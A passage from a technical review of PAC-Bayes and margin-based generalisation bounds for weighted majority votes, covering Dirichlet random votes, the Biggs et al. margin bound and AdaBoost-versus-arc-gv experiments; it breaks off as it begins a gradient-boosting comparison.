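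Growing each tree from half as many resampled examples enlarges the small overlaps, so that two trees share about 37% of the data as out-of-bag examples. This lowered the second-order bound on 13 of the 16 datasets where it was below 1. On Splice the bound fell from 0.44 to 0.36, but the test error rose from 3.0% to 3.4%.

### Choosing weights by minimising a bound

These guarantees hold for every set of weights at once, so an algorithm can choose the weights that minimise the bound. Minimising the first-order bound is a bad idea because it puts nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees, whose errors have little chance to cancel. Masegosa and his colleagues measured how this affects the test error of their forests.

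| Dataset | Equal weights | Minimising the first-order bound | Minimising the second-order bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 3.6% | 15.0% | 3.8% |
| MNIST | 3.1% | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| Splice | 3.0% | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| Adult | 16.9% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

Minimising the first-order bound lowered the guarantee more than minimising the second-order bound did, but it made the classifier much worse. Minimising the second-order bound kept the weight spread over many trees and left the test error almost unchanged.

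The C-bound also accounts for cancelling errors, but it is hard to minimise because it is a ratio of two averages. The MinCq algorithm in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* gets around this by requiring every voter to have a mirror image that always gives the opposite answer, and by letting weight move only between the two. Weight therefore can't move from a poor tree to a good one. When Lorenzen and his colleagues minimised this form of the bound on random forests, the weights stayed almost equal.

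Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, removed the restriction, minimised a PAC-Bayes guarantee on the C-bound by gradient descent, and reported guarantees below 1. Leblanc and Germain later included one of the 2021 algorithms in a comparison using decision stumps on seven two-class datasets. Its guarantees ranged from 0.22 on the mushroom data to 1.00 on Haberman, and the first-order bound was lower on all seven datasets.

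Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, avoided the ratio by keeping a free parameter in the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which plays the role of a in the function ((a − M)/a)². For a fixed a, the average of that function is

1 − (2/a) × mean margin + (1/a²) × mean squared margin.

This is a plain sum of two averages, and an algorithm can alternate between improving the weights and improving a. If the averages are known exactly, the best a gives the full improvement of the C-bound over the second-order bound. To sharpen the estimates, Wu and her colleagues also derived a PAC-Bayes version of Bennett's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the estimated quantity.

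### Drawing more than two voters

The binomial bound, from Lacasse and co-authors in 2010 and a related paper by Shawe-Taylor and Hardoon a year earlier, extends the first-order bound in another direction. Draw N voters according to the weights and check whether at least half of them are wrong. Where the full vote errs, each draw is wrong with probability at least ½, so at least half of the draws are wrong with probability at least ½. Therefore

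true error ≤ 2 × the probability that at least half of N drawn voters are wrong.

For N = 1 this is the first-order bound. If every margin is 0.2, so that 40% of the weight is wrong on each example, the bound is 0.80 for one draw, 0.73 for ten and 0.05 for 100. But the PAC-Bayes guarantee multiplies the KL divergence by N, which loosens it. With 2,000 examples and weights spread over 25 of 100 voters, as before, 100 draws give a guarantee of 0.27.

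This is much better than the sharpened Biggs–Guedj bound, which was 0.65 for the same weights and margins just above 0.2. The Biggs–Guedj bound used 1,521 draws to approximate the vote almost perfectly, while the binomial bound uses a rougher approximation and doubles the result.

*On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) compares the first-order, second-order and binomial bounds on 15 datasets, minimising each bound to choose the weights. It uses stumps for the two-class tasks and random forests for the others, with 100 draws for the binomial bound. Each cell gives the guarantee and then the test error.

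| Dataset | First-order | Second-order | Binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12% / 4.6% | 21% / 4.6% | 11% / 1.1% |
| CodRNA | 49% / 24% | 61% / 23% | 36% / 12% |
| MNIST | 47% / 22% | 45% / 14% | 31% / 14% |
| Haberman | 76% / 25% | 111% / 24% | 80% / 26% |
| Protein | 113% / 54% | 139% / 63% | 127% / 59% |

Of the three bounds, the binomial bound was the tightest on ten datasets, the first-order bound on the other five, and the second-order bound on none. Those five included the three smallest datasets, where the binomial bound's penalty of 100 times the KL divergence is large.

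Leblanc and Germain had found nearly the opposite a year earlier, with the first-order bound tighter than the binomial bound on 11 of 12 datasets. They had also tried drawing the weights of a whole vote from a Gaussian distribution instead of drawing single voters, and reported whichever method worked better for each bound. This choice of method may explain much of the difference. On MNIST, their first-order upper bound on the error was 27%, and the test error was 8%.

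In the 2026 comparison, all three bounds gave guarantees more than twice the test error on all 15 datasets. When one tree dominates the vote, the Gibbs error is nearly the same as the vote's error, so the factor of two only loosens the bound.

Leblanc and Germain's partition bound reduces that loss. The factor of two covers the case where exactly half of the weight is wrong, which may be impossible with the actual weights. Three equally weighted voters can lose a vote only if at least two of them are wrong, so at least two thirds of the weight is wrong and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the vote is wrong only if the first voter is wrong, so the factor falls to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Computing the factor requires finding the most even split of the weights, which is computationally hard in general when there are many of them, but existing algorithms can do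 it for ensembles of this size.

The factor is smallest when the weights are very uneven, so Leblanc and Germain adjusted the weights after training, for example by setting the smallest ones to zero. On MNIST they obtained a guarantee of 23.6%, just above the test error of 22.6%. Minimising the second-order or binomial bound on the same task gave looser guarantees, of 45% and 36% respectively, but the resulting votes misclassified only about 4% of the test images.

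## Can a margin bound be made tight enough to use?

Most of the guarantees so far come from drawing single voters at random. A stump may be wrong on a third of all examples however well its ensemble does, so the proofs need a factor of two or very many draws to turn a bound on single voters into a bound on the vote. In *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*, Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021) drew whole votes instead. Each draw gives every voter a weight, and the resulting weighted vote makes the prediction. A year later, Biggs and colleagues used these random votes to prove a margin bound for a fixed vote.

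### Random votes

The draws come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter αᵢ for each of the n voters, and its density at the weights θ₁, …, θₙ is proportional to the product of θᵢ^(αᵢ − 1) over all voters. The parameters can also be written as αᵢ = Kθᵢ, where θ is now the average list of weights and K, the sum of the parameters, is the concentration. The larger K is, the closer the draws stay to the average. If every parameter is 1, all lists of weights are equally likely. Parameters below 1 favour lists in which a few voters hold nearly all the weight.

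The method works because of the Dirichlet distribution's aggregation property. If several voters are merged into one, the merged weight has the same distribution as the weight of a single voter whose parameter is the sum of theirs. With two classes, suppose the voters that are right on an example hold a total weight of r. In a random draw, their total weight follows a Beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution for two voters, with parameters Kr and K(1 − r). The drawn vote errs if this weight is at most ½, and standard software computes the probability of an error directly, however many voters there are.

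Example C in the five-voter table had a weight of 0.55 on the correct side. A drawn vote misclassifies it about 16% of the time at K = 100 and about 0.07% at K = 1,000.

The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to random votes just as it does to random voters:

average true error of drawn votes ≤ kl⁻¹(their average training error, (D + ln(2√m/δ))/m).

Here D is the KL divergence between the Dirichlet distribution that produces the votes and one fixed in advance. Unlike the Gibbs error, the average error of whole votes is low when the voters' errors cancel. Both terms have explicit, differentiable formulas, so Zantedeschi and colleagues could choose the Dirichlet parameters by minimising the bound.

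They tried this on "two moons", an artificial task in which the classes are two interlocking half-circles. Zantedeschi's slides, *Voting classifiers* (2023), give the guarantees obtained by minimising each bound.

| Stumps | First-order | Second-order | Binomial | Random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The values in the last column rise with the number of stumps because D does. Zantedeschi and colleagues call this a downside of their method, and add that D ignores redundancy, so ten copies of one stump add as much to D as ten different stumps.

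On real datasets the random votes again had the lowest guarantees, all of them below 1, but their test errors were not as good. On Adult with stumps, for example, their test error was 22.5%, compared with 16.2% from minimising the binomial bound.

These guarantees are for a classifier that draws new weights for every prediction. Most users want a fixed vote, and the natural choice is the vote with the average weights θ. If that vote errs on an example, then r is at most ½, and a drawn vote errs there with probability at least ½. The fixed vote's true error is therefore at most twice the average error of the drawn votes. D isn't multiplied as well, unlike the KL divergence in the second-order and binomial bounds. But a guarantee of 12% for the drawn votes still becomes 24% for the fixed one, and more data doesn't remove the factor of two.

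### Removing the factor of two

The factor of two covers the case in which the fixed vote is tied or nearly tied, so that drawn votes fall on either side at random. If the margins are large, drawn votes nearly always agree with the fixed one. The proof by Biggs and colleagues uses this agreement and has the same outline as the 1998 proof, with a random list of weights in place of a small sample of voters.

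1. Start from the actual weights θ, choose K, and draw new weights from the Dirichlet distribution with parameters Kθ.
2. By the aggregation property, the drawn weight on the right side of an example follows a Beta distribution with mean r. An inequality proved by Marchal and Arbel in 2017 says that it exceeds r by more than t with probability at most exp(−2(K + 1)t²), and the same holds for falling short. The number of voters does not appear.
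3. The margin is 2r − 1, so it moves by γ/2 when the weight moves by γ/4. The drawn margin therefore strays by more than γ/2 in a given direction with probability at most

   s = exp(−(K + 1)γ²/8).

4. On new data, wherever the fixed vote errs, either the drawn vote has a margin of at most γ/2 or its margin has strayed upwards. The true error is thus at most the drawn votes' average true margin loss at γ/2, plus s.
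5. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds that true margin loss using the drawn votes' training margin loss at γ/2.
6. On the training data, the drawn votes' margin loss at γ/2 is at most the fixed vote's margin loss L at γ, plus s.

Together, for a threshold γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, all weights θ and all K satisfy

true error ≤ kl⁻¹(L + s, (D + ln(2√m/δ))/m) + s.

With more than two classes, the proof merges the voters into three groups: those for the right label, those for its strongest rival, and the rest. This leaves s unchanged, so the bound also covers multi-class votes, unlike the two older margin bounds with explicit constants.

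The published theorem has a smaller term, exp(−(K + 1)γ²/4), but its exponent is too large by a factor of two. Biggs and colleagues apply a version of the inequality for Dirichlet vectors that is claimed to hold in every direction, and it fails for the difference between two weights. A tied vote with K = 1,000 is a counterexample. The drawn weight on the correct side has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0158. For γ = 0.2, the margin moves too far if this weight exceeds 0.55, which has a probability of about 0.0008. The published formula gives an upper limit of only 0.00005. Replacing the 4 with 8 raises the limit to 0.007, which is enough.

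Fortunately, the correction costs little. Doubling K brings s back to the published value, and the effect of this on D is small.

### What D charges for

With a prior under which all weight lists are equally likely, the divergence is

D = ln Γ(K) − ln Γ(n) − Σ ln Γ(Kθᵢ) + Σ (Kθᵢ − 1)(ψ(Kθᵢ) − ψ(K)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. When every Kθᵢ is well above 1, D is close to

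((n − 1)/2) ln(K/17.1) + ½ Σ ln(1/θᵢ) − ln((n − 1)!).

The first term grows with the precision of the weights. A vote with n voters has n − 1 free weights, and a larger K means specifying each of them more exactly. For 100 voters, doubling K adds about 34 to D, or about 0.017 to the complexity term at 2,000 examples. The second term penalises uneven weights and is smallest when all the weights are equal.

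The user can choose K after seeing the data. For 100 equally weighted voters, 2,000 examples, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.2 and no margin errors, the corrected bound is 0.24 at K = 500, 0.07 at K = 1,000, 0.05 at K = 1,600 and 0.08 at K = 5,000. The bound is loose when K is too small because the drawn votes don't reliably approximate the fixed vote, and it loosens again when K is too large because the added complexity makes the approximation more precise than the margins require.

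The next table compares the bound at four thresholds with the sharpened Biggs–Guedj bound. All the voters have equal weights.

| Threshold γ | K | Published formula | Corrected, with K doubled | Sharpened Biggs–Guedj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 | above 1 |
| 0.02 | 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.16 | above 1 |

The improvement is very large, and it is greatest for small margins. A categorical bound needs a number of draws proportional to 1/γ², and each draw loosens the bound. Here K also has to grow like 1/γ², but D depends only on log K. Even at a margin of 0.02, the bound is still well below the 50% error of random guessing.

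This is consistent with the lower bounds for large-margin votes, which apply to bounds that depend only on the margins, the number of examples and the size of H. D also depends on the individual weights. When the weights are uneven, D grows roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while the categorical bounds grow only with ln |H|.

### Uneven weights and zeros

Equal weights are the best case. The next table changes only the weights, still with 100 voters, 2,000 examples, γ = 0.2 and no margin errors.

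| Weights | Published formula, K = 1,000 | Corrected, K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| all 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| half 0.001, half 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| half 0.0001, half 0.0199 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| any weight equal to zero | vacuous | vacuous |

In the third row, half of the voters have almost no influence, yet they account for most of the bound. Their parameters Kθᵢ are only 0.1 at K = 1,000, and a parameter far below 1 adds a lot to D under a uniform prior. Raising K to 6,000 lowers the bound to 0.14. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that D is infinite when a weight is exactly zero, and that the older bounds can still be useful in that case, although theirs is not.

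AdaBoost adds one voter per round, so after 25 rounds at most 25 of the available stumps have positive weight and the rest have zero. As it stands, the Dirichlet bound gives no guarantee for such a vote.

A small change to the vote can fix this if there are few voters. Suppose 25 of 100 voters share the weight equally and every training margin is just above 0.2. If each of the other 75 voters is given a weight of 0.001, and the 25 original weights are reduced equally to keep the total weight unchanged, every margin is still at least 0.11. At γ = 0.1 and K = 8,000, the corrected bound for the altered vote is 0.12. For the original vote, the sharpened Biggs–Guedj bound, with its complexity term adjusted to the weights, was 0.65, and the binomial bound was 0.27.

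The same trick fails when the vote uses 25 out of 10,000 stumps. Even if the unused stumps share a tenth of the weight, D is above 20,000, and the bound divides it by only 2,000 examples. D is this large because a vote dominated by 25 stumps is almost impossible under the uniform prior. But the theorem allows any Dirichlet prior fixed in advance. Setting all 10,000 prior parameters to 0.001 favours votes with few active voters. If the unused stumps keep that value in the posterior, they add nothing to D and hold about 0.1% of the weight in total. D falls to about 273, and the bound at γ = 0.1 and K = 8,000 is 0.13.

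So sparse votes are less of an obstacle than the infinite divergence suggests. However, Biggs and colleagues used only uniform priors, and their experiments don't show how such a prior would do on real AdaBoost ensembles. When Zantedeschi and colleagues varied the prior for their random votes, priors favouring few active voters generally worked better on Protein, while priors favouring nearly equal weights worked better on MNIST.

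### Results on real data

Biggs and colleagues first compared their Dirichlet bound with the two older margin bounds on the five two-class datasets, using the published exponent. Their bound was the lowest in almost every case, and often close to the test error. The corrected exponent would raise these values somewhat, especially with many voters and few examples, but the calculations above suggest that the ranking would mostly stay the same.

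On the Haberman dataset, with ten unanimous trees and 122 examples, the sharpened Biggs–Guedj bound cannot go below about 0.6. If the trees have equal weights, the new, corrected Dirichlet bound can reach 0.14, even including the penalty for searching over 1,000 thresholds.

The exception was Adult with stumps, where the older bounds were lower at first. The researchers had chosen K for each threshold with a golden-section search, which repeatedly narrows an interval and can stop at a local minimum. A wider search lowered the average bound to 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over the five splits. This is below the older bounds but still above the error rate of always predicting the lower income.

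Part of the problem on Adult may be duplicate stumps. The dataset has 123 features, which give a grid of 1,476 stumps, but every feature is either 0 or 1. Nearly all the thresholds on a feature therefore split the data in the same way, and each copy counts separately towards D. Merging the copies would be easy to test and would leave every prediction unchanged. By the aggregation property, the merged weights would still follow a Dirichlet distribution, and if the prior is merged in the same way, merging cannot increase the divergence.

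The second comparison used forests on ten datasets. Five of these have more than two classes. Protein has three; MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Pendigits have ten each; and Sensorless has eleven. The researchers chose the weights by minimising the first-order bound, the second-order bound, the binomial bound or the factor-two bound for random votes. They then evaluated the Dirichlet bound on the resulting vote.

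In every case, the Dirichlet bound was lower than the bound that training had minimised, even though the weights were chosen to suit that other bound. Biggs and colleagues suggest that this is because the other bounds contain factors that cannot shrink. For example, the first-order bound can never fall below twice the training error of the Gibbs classifier.

In most of these cases, the result was also very close to a test-set bound. Biggs and colleagues conclude that the problem of getting sharp guarantees from training data alone is "effectively solved in many cases", and that people could use their test data to train better voters.

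This conclusion is too generous for forests. The trees were trained on one half of the training data and the guarantee was computed on the other, so the method had already held out data, much like a test set. The second half was also used to set the weights, but there were only ten, and equal weights usually work well in a random forest. A user who fixed equal weights could apply an ordinary test-set bound to that half and get a slightly better guarantee. The stumps are a fairer test because they used all the training data without a split.

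### Training on the bound

The margin loss in the bound is a count, so small changes to the weights usually leave it unchanged, and gradient descent cannot minimise it. Biggs and colleagues therefore proved a second version that uses the average margin loss of the drawn votes instead of the fixed vote's margin loss. With two classes, a drawn vote has a margin of at most γ when the correct voters hold at most (1 + γ)/2 of the weight, and the Beta distribution gives the probability of this as a smooth function of the parameters. With more classes, the formula gives only an upper limit on the probability, and Zantedeschi lists exact multi-class bounds as an open problem.

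This version skips step 6 of the proof, so it removes the randomness only once and can use the whole of γ to do it. Removing the randomness adds a term of exp(−(K + 1)γ²) to the bound in the published theorem, or exp(−(K + 1)γ²/2) with the corrected exponent.

With forests, minimising this bound gave guarantees at least as low as those of six rival objectives on all ten datasets, with competitive test errors. With stumps, its guarantees were still the lowest, but training sometimes stopped at a poor local minimum. Biggs and colleagues suspect this happens because the objective is far from convex and its exponential term pushes K strongly upwards. They suggest replacing kl⁻¹ with a relaxation that has fewer local minima. For now, a user can train the vote another way and evaluate the first version of the bound afterwards.

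### Does the bound reaffirm margin theory?

Biggs and colleagues observe that the weak results of the older bounds could count as a "null result" for margin theory. If large margins explain why ensembles generalise, a bound based on margins should give useful guarantees for real ensembles. They argue that their own bound does, and that its sharp results reaffirm the theory. They are more cautious in the abstract, where they say only that their work adds "perspective to the debate".

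A proof that relies on margins can now give useful bounds for majority votes over dozens or hundreds of stumps. This answers one objection raised by the older, vacuous bounds, that margins might carry too little information for a useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes. Those bounds were vacuous largely because of weaknesses in their proofs.

It is harder to tell how much of the bound's tightness comes from the margins. The paper's introduction refers to "near-sharp bounds based on margins alone", but the complexity term also depends on the weights. In the table of uneven weights, the first and third votes have no margin errors at the same threshold, yet the corrected bound is 0.06 for one and 0.17 for the other. Biggs and colleagues note this dependence and say that studying it could add nuance to the theory.

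The size of the margins also matters less than in the older theory. Reducing γ from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the corrected bound from 0.06 to 0.16, whereas a penalty proportional to 1/γ² would grow a hundredfold. In the paper's plots for weights drawn at random, the bound hardly improves once γ passes a certain point, and the best γ in the experiments was often small. In this bound, the margin determines how precisely the weights have to be specified. Larger margins allow rougher weights, but most of the bound comes from the number of weights and how uneven they are.

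The most impressive values in the worked example are the least informative, because they use equal weights, which could have been chosen before seeing the data. The test-set bound then applies to all 2,000 examples and, with no errors, gives 0.0015 without using margins. The Dirichlet bound is useful only when the data determine the weights, and D is then larger.

The forests are weak evidence for a similar reason. Ten equally weighted trees cannot have a margin strictly between 0 and 0.2, so at any threshold in that range the margin loss is the share of errors and ties. On Adult, with 13,024 examples, the corrected bound would then be only about 0.03 above an error rate of 0.17. Even the crude VC bound for votes over ten fixed voters, which ignores margins, adds only 0.085. The guarantees are good because there are few weights to learn and thousands of examples. They don't explain why the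 trees generalise, since the trees were trained on the other half of the data.

None of these votes came from AdaBoost either, the algorithm that margin theory was developed to explain. The weights came from minimising PAC-Bayes bounds, most of which penalise distance from a uniform prior and so discourage very uneven weights. The letter ensemble's 1,000 trees were grown on the same data used to set their weights, so the voters come from a set far too large to give each one a parameter. Even under a prior that favours few active voters, the penalty for identifying each of the 1,000 trees would be about 1,400 by the earlier rough count, and there are only 16,000 examples.

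### Doing without margins

Two later papers also use Dirichlet distributions to certify a fixed vote, but without a margin threshold. They help show which part of the 2022 proof is responsible for its success, although neither includes the 2022 bound in its main comparison.

Leblanc and Germain extended their partition bound to Dirichlet draws. In the earlier example with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the fixed vote errs only if at least 0.7 of the weight is wrong. When it does, almost every vote drawn at K = 100 is also wrong, so the factor falls to nearly 1, compared with 1.43 when the bound draws single voters. But with hundreds of similar weights, the factor stays near 2 because the voters can be split into two groups of almost exactly equal weight.

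The results vary accordingly. The cells below give the partition bound's guarantee, then the test error, for each of the two kinds of draw. The Adult and Haberman results are for stumps, and the others are for forests.

| Dataset | Single voters | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 46.4% / 22.2% | 23.2% / 21.7% |
| Haberman | 37.8% / 26.5% | 73.6% / 34.2% |
| MNIST | 23.6% / 22.6% | 31.3% / 4.3% |
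| Pendigits | 10.6% / 8.3% | 8.9% / 1.4% |
| Sensorless | 3.4% / 2.9% | 1.4% / 0.4% |

On Adult, the guarantee is much lower than the 36% from the Dirichlet margin bound, though the stumps and the training differed. It is barely below the error of always predicting the lower income, so it guarantees very little improvement over that rule. The Sensorless result is far more useful, because guessing among eleven conditions would usually be wrong.

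Bastian and colleagues took a more direct route. They train a Dirichlet distribution, draw a single list of weights from it, and keep that vote for all future predictions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and the draw, its true error is at most

kl⁻¹(its training error, (ln(Q/P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m),

where Q and P are the densities of the posterior and the prior at the weights drawn. PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind, for one random draw, are called disintegrated. The formula has no margin loss, no factor of two and no cost for removing randomness. In exchange, the user has to accept whichever vote the draw produces. The guarantee does not cover the vote with the average weights, nor the best of several draws unless the user divides δ among them.

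These guarantees were much tighter than the first-order, second-order and binomial ones on all the datasets tested, and usually only slightly looser than those for random votes. A second version replaces the density ratio with a Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. It was faster to train but consistently looser.

This suggests that much of the tightness of the 2022 bound comes from drawing whole votes, because the bound then accounts for errors that cancel. The margin threshold and a single draw are both ways to return to a fixed vote. Margins still matter indirectly in the second method, because a vote drawn near θ makes few training errors only if the margins of θ are large compared with the random variation in the weights, which is about 1/√K. If the margins are small, training has to raise K, which also raises the density ratio. Both methods favour a vote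 that stays accurate when its weights change slightly, and a large margin on most examples makes a vote robust in this way.

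## Do larger margins go with lower test error?

A bound that exceeds 1 on every dataset could still rank classifiers correctly. If classifiers with lower bounds usually make fewer errors on new data, the theory depends on the right quantities and only its constants are poor. This is easy to test for margin bounds because, when two votes use the same set H and the same number of examples, the 1998 bound and its successors each give them different values only if their training margins differ. A vote with larger margins across the whole distribution gets the lower bound, so it should also have the lower test error.

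### Maximising the smallest margin

The most direct test is to enlarge the margins on purpose. Each training margin is a weighted sum of the voters' answers, so a linear program can find the weights that maximise the smallest margin. It maximises ρ, subject to every training margin being at least ρ and the weights being non-negative and summing to 1. A standard solver finds the exact optimum.

In *Boosting in the Limit* (1998), Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans used linear programs to raise the smallest margin above AdaBoost's, but the resulting votes did worse on test data more often than not. Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues, in *Boosting Revisited* (2025), describe the linear program as sensitive to noisy data and unstable when there are few voters relative to the number of examples. At the optimum, only the examples with exactly the smallest margin constrain the weights, so a few mislabelled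 examples can determine the whole vote.

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, reached the same goal with a boosting algorithm. He described voting as a game in which one player picks a training example and the other picks a weighted combination of voters. The second player's best strategy is the vote with the largest smallest margin. His algorithm, arc-gv, converges to it and differs from AdaBoost only in the voting weights. If voter hₜ has weighted error εₜ, its edge is eₜ = 1 − 2εₜ, and arc-gv gives it the weight

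αₜ = ½ ln((1 + eₜ)/(1 − eₜ)) − ½ ln((1 + ρₜ)/(1 − ρₜ)),

where ρₜ is the smallest training margin so far. The first term is AdaBoost's weight. For a voter with a weighted error of 0.2, the edge is 0.6 and AdaBoost's weight is 0.69. If the smallest margin is already 0.5, arc-gv subtracts 0.55 and gives the voter a weight of only 0.14. A voter whose edge is no larger than the smallest margin gets no weight.

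Breiman ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with decision trees pruned to a fixed number of leaves. With 16 leaves, arc-gv's margins were larger across the whole distribution, but its test error was higher in almost every case. His sharper bound, based on the smallest margin, made this result harder to reconcile with the theory. He concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

### Deeper trees

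Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment on five two-class tasks: diagnosing breast cancer, classifying radar signals from the ionosphere, the Splice DNA task, and two handwritten-digit tasks. They used trees with 16 leaves and averaged over ten random splits of the data. The margins of arc-gv were clearly larger than AdaBoost's only after 500 rounds, not Breiman's 100. In each pair below, the first number is for AdaBoost and the second for arc-gv.

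| Dataset | Test error | Smallest margin | Mean tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% / 3.04% | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% / 7.69% | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% / 1.76% | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% / 2.38% | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18% / 3.45% | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Breiman's finding held on all five datasets. The gap was large on ionosphere, but each test set there had only 36 examples, so it amounts to one or two extra mistakes per split.

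Reyzin and Schapire's explanation, shown in the last column, is that arc-gv's trees were deeper, even though Breiman had fixed the number of leaves so that both algorithms would use equally complex voters. A deeper tree applies more tests in sequence to some inputs and can fit small groups of examples more closely. Margin bounds depend on the complexity of the voters as well as on the margins, and arc-gv may have gained its margins by drawing on a richer set of trees.

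To check this, Reyzin and Schapire measured how much each single tree overfitted, meaning its test error minus its training error. The average gap was slightly larger for arc-gv than for AdaBoost on every dataset. It was 4.1 percentage points against 3.5 on the breast cancer data, and 2.0 against 1.9 on digits 1 and 7. On those digits, arc-gv's error was nearly twice AdaBoost's although their trees were almost equally deep, so depth can hardly explain the whole difference there.

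Correcting for depth would also probably not make the 1998 bound rank the two algorithms correctly. In the task with digits 4 and 9, each image has 196 pixels with four intensity levels, so there are 588 possible tests. A tree with 16 leaves contains 15 tests. Choosing the tests contributes about 96 to ln |H|, and labelling the leaves contributes another 11. There are about 9.7 million possible tree shapes, so the shape contributes at most 16, and a limit on depth reduces only this part. Even if all of AdaBoost's trees had the same shape, its ln |H| would be only 13% lower, at 107 instead of 123. AdaBoost's smaller margin, 0.49 instead of 0.53, raises 1/γ² by 17%, so the bound at the smallest margin would still favour arc-gv.

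Reyzin and Schapire claim only that arc-gv's higher error "no longer qualitatively contradicts the margin theory". Their experiment shows that Breiman's comparison was unfair, but that isn't a success for the theory.

### The comparison with stumps

Decision stumps all have the same depth, so they allow a fairer test. Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with stumps and averaged the results over 100 trials. AdaBoost's figure again comes first in each pair.

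| Dataset | Test error | Smallest margin | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29% / 4.15% | −0.06 / −0.01 | 0.27 / 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58% / 10.27% | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.09 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.10% / 1.12% | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.28% / 6.38% | −0.07 / −0.02 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Splice | 6.79% / 7.22% | −0.07 / −0.01 | 0.21 / 0.06 |

Without deeper trees, arc-gv could no longer enlarge all the margins. Its smallest margin was larger than AdaBoost's on three datasets, but this came with much smaller margins on the other examples. AdaBoost had the larger mean margin on all five datasets and the lower test error on four. Reyzin and Schapire concluded that the theory, which concerns the whole distribution of margins, no longer predicts lower test error for arc-gv.

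This result supports the theory in direction but not in size. AdaBoost's mean margins were two to four times as large as arc-gv's, which would make a penalty proportional to 1/γ² about 5 to 16 times smaller. Yet the test errors differed by at most 0.7 percentage points, and AdaBoost's was higher on the breast cancer data. With more rounds, the two algorithms' margins converged, and so did their test errors.

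In every case Reyzin and Schapire tried, AdaBoost had a larger mean margin than arc-gv. They left open whether any type of voter with constant complexity would let arc-gv produce larger margins overall. Such a voter would allow the decisive test of the margin theory, because the theory would then predict lower test error for arc-gv.

### Equilibrium margins

*On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms* (Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) argued that this reply to Breiman was incomplete. Arc-gv with stumps still tended to have the larger minimum margin and the higher error, and the sharpest bound with known constants was still Breiman's, which depends on the minimum margin. The mean margin doesn't appear in the 1998 bound, so a larger mean doesn't imply a smaller bound.

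They therefore proved a bound that is always at least as sharp as Breiman's and depends on the whole margin distribution. It is almost the same as Gao and Zhou's later k-th margin bound. It has ln |H| where theirs has ln(2|H|), though the proof requires the extra factor of 2 because of how it divides δ. The equilibrium margin is the threshold that gives the lowest bound, and the equilibrium error is the share of training examples with margins below it.

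If one vote has an equilibrium margin at least as large as another's and an equilibrium error no larger, its margin bound is no higher, so it should do at least as well on new data. If the vote with the larger equilibrium margin also has the larger equilibrium error, this rule doesn't predict which will do better.

Wang and colleagues compared AdaBoost and arc-gv on ten datasets, using 500 rounds and stumps restricted to 100 thresholds per feature. The rule predicted lower test error for AdaBoost on eight datasets and made no prediction on the other two. Of those eight, AdaBoost's test error was lower on six, equal on one and higher on one. The minimum margin was a far worse predictor. It was larger for arc-gv on nine datasets, but arc-gv had the lower test error on only one of them.

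This record is better than that of Breiman's bound, but the test was easy. The rule never favoured arc-gv, so it did no better than always choosing AdaBoost. That simpler rule was also right on the two datasets where the equilibrium margin made no prediction. If the two algorithms were equally good, AdaBoost would win at least six of the seven untied comparisons about 6% of the time. Most of the differences in test error were also small, such as 25.5% against 25.6% on a diabetes dataset.

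The bound guaranteed nothing in these experiments, even at the "best" threshold. On "letter", with the alphabet split into two halves, AdaBoost's equilibrium margin was 0.078, and 64.5% of the training examples had margins below it. The bound is therefore above 0.645 before adding any penalty, while the test error was 17.4%. With the penalty, the kl⁻¹ term is within one part in 10¹⁵ of 1, and adding ln |H|/m takes the total above 1. The same calculation gives a value above 1 for AdaBoost on all ten datasets.

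### AdaBoost against LightGBM

The most serious counterexample to the ranking came from gradient boosting. Like AdaBoost, it adds one tree at a time, but the leaves hold numbers instead of labels, and the algorithm chooses those numbers to correct the sum of the earlier trees' outputs. LightGBM is a widely used implementation.

In *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, Grønlund and colleagues compared gradient boosting with AdaBoost on four datasets, training on a random half of each. Both methods ran for 200 rounds and used trees with the same number of leaves on each dataset. The task in Forest Cover (495,141 examples, 256 leaves per tree) is to predict which of two types of forest grows on a patch of land. Boone (65,032 examples, 96 leaves) and Higgs (a sample of two million, 512 leaves) come from particle physics. Diabetes has 768 patients, and its trees had 5 leaves.

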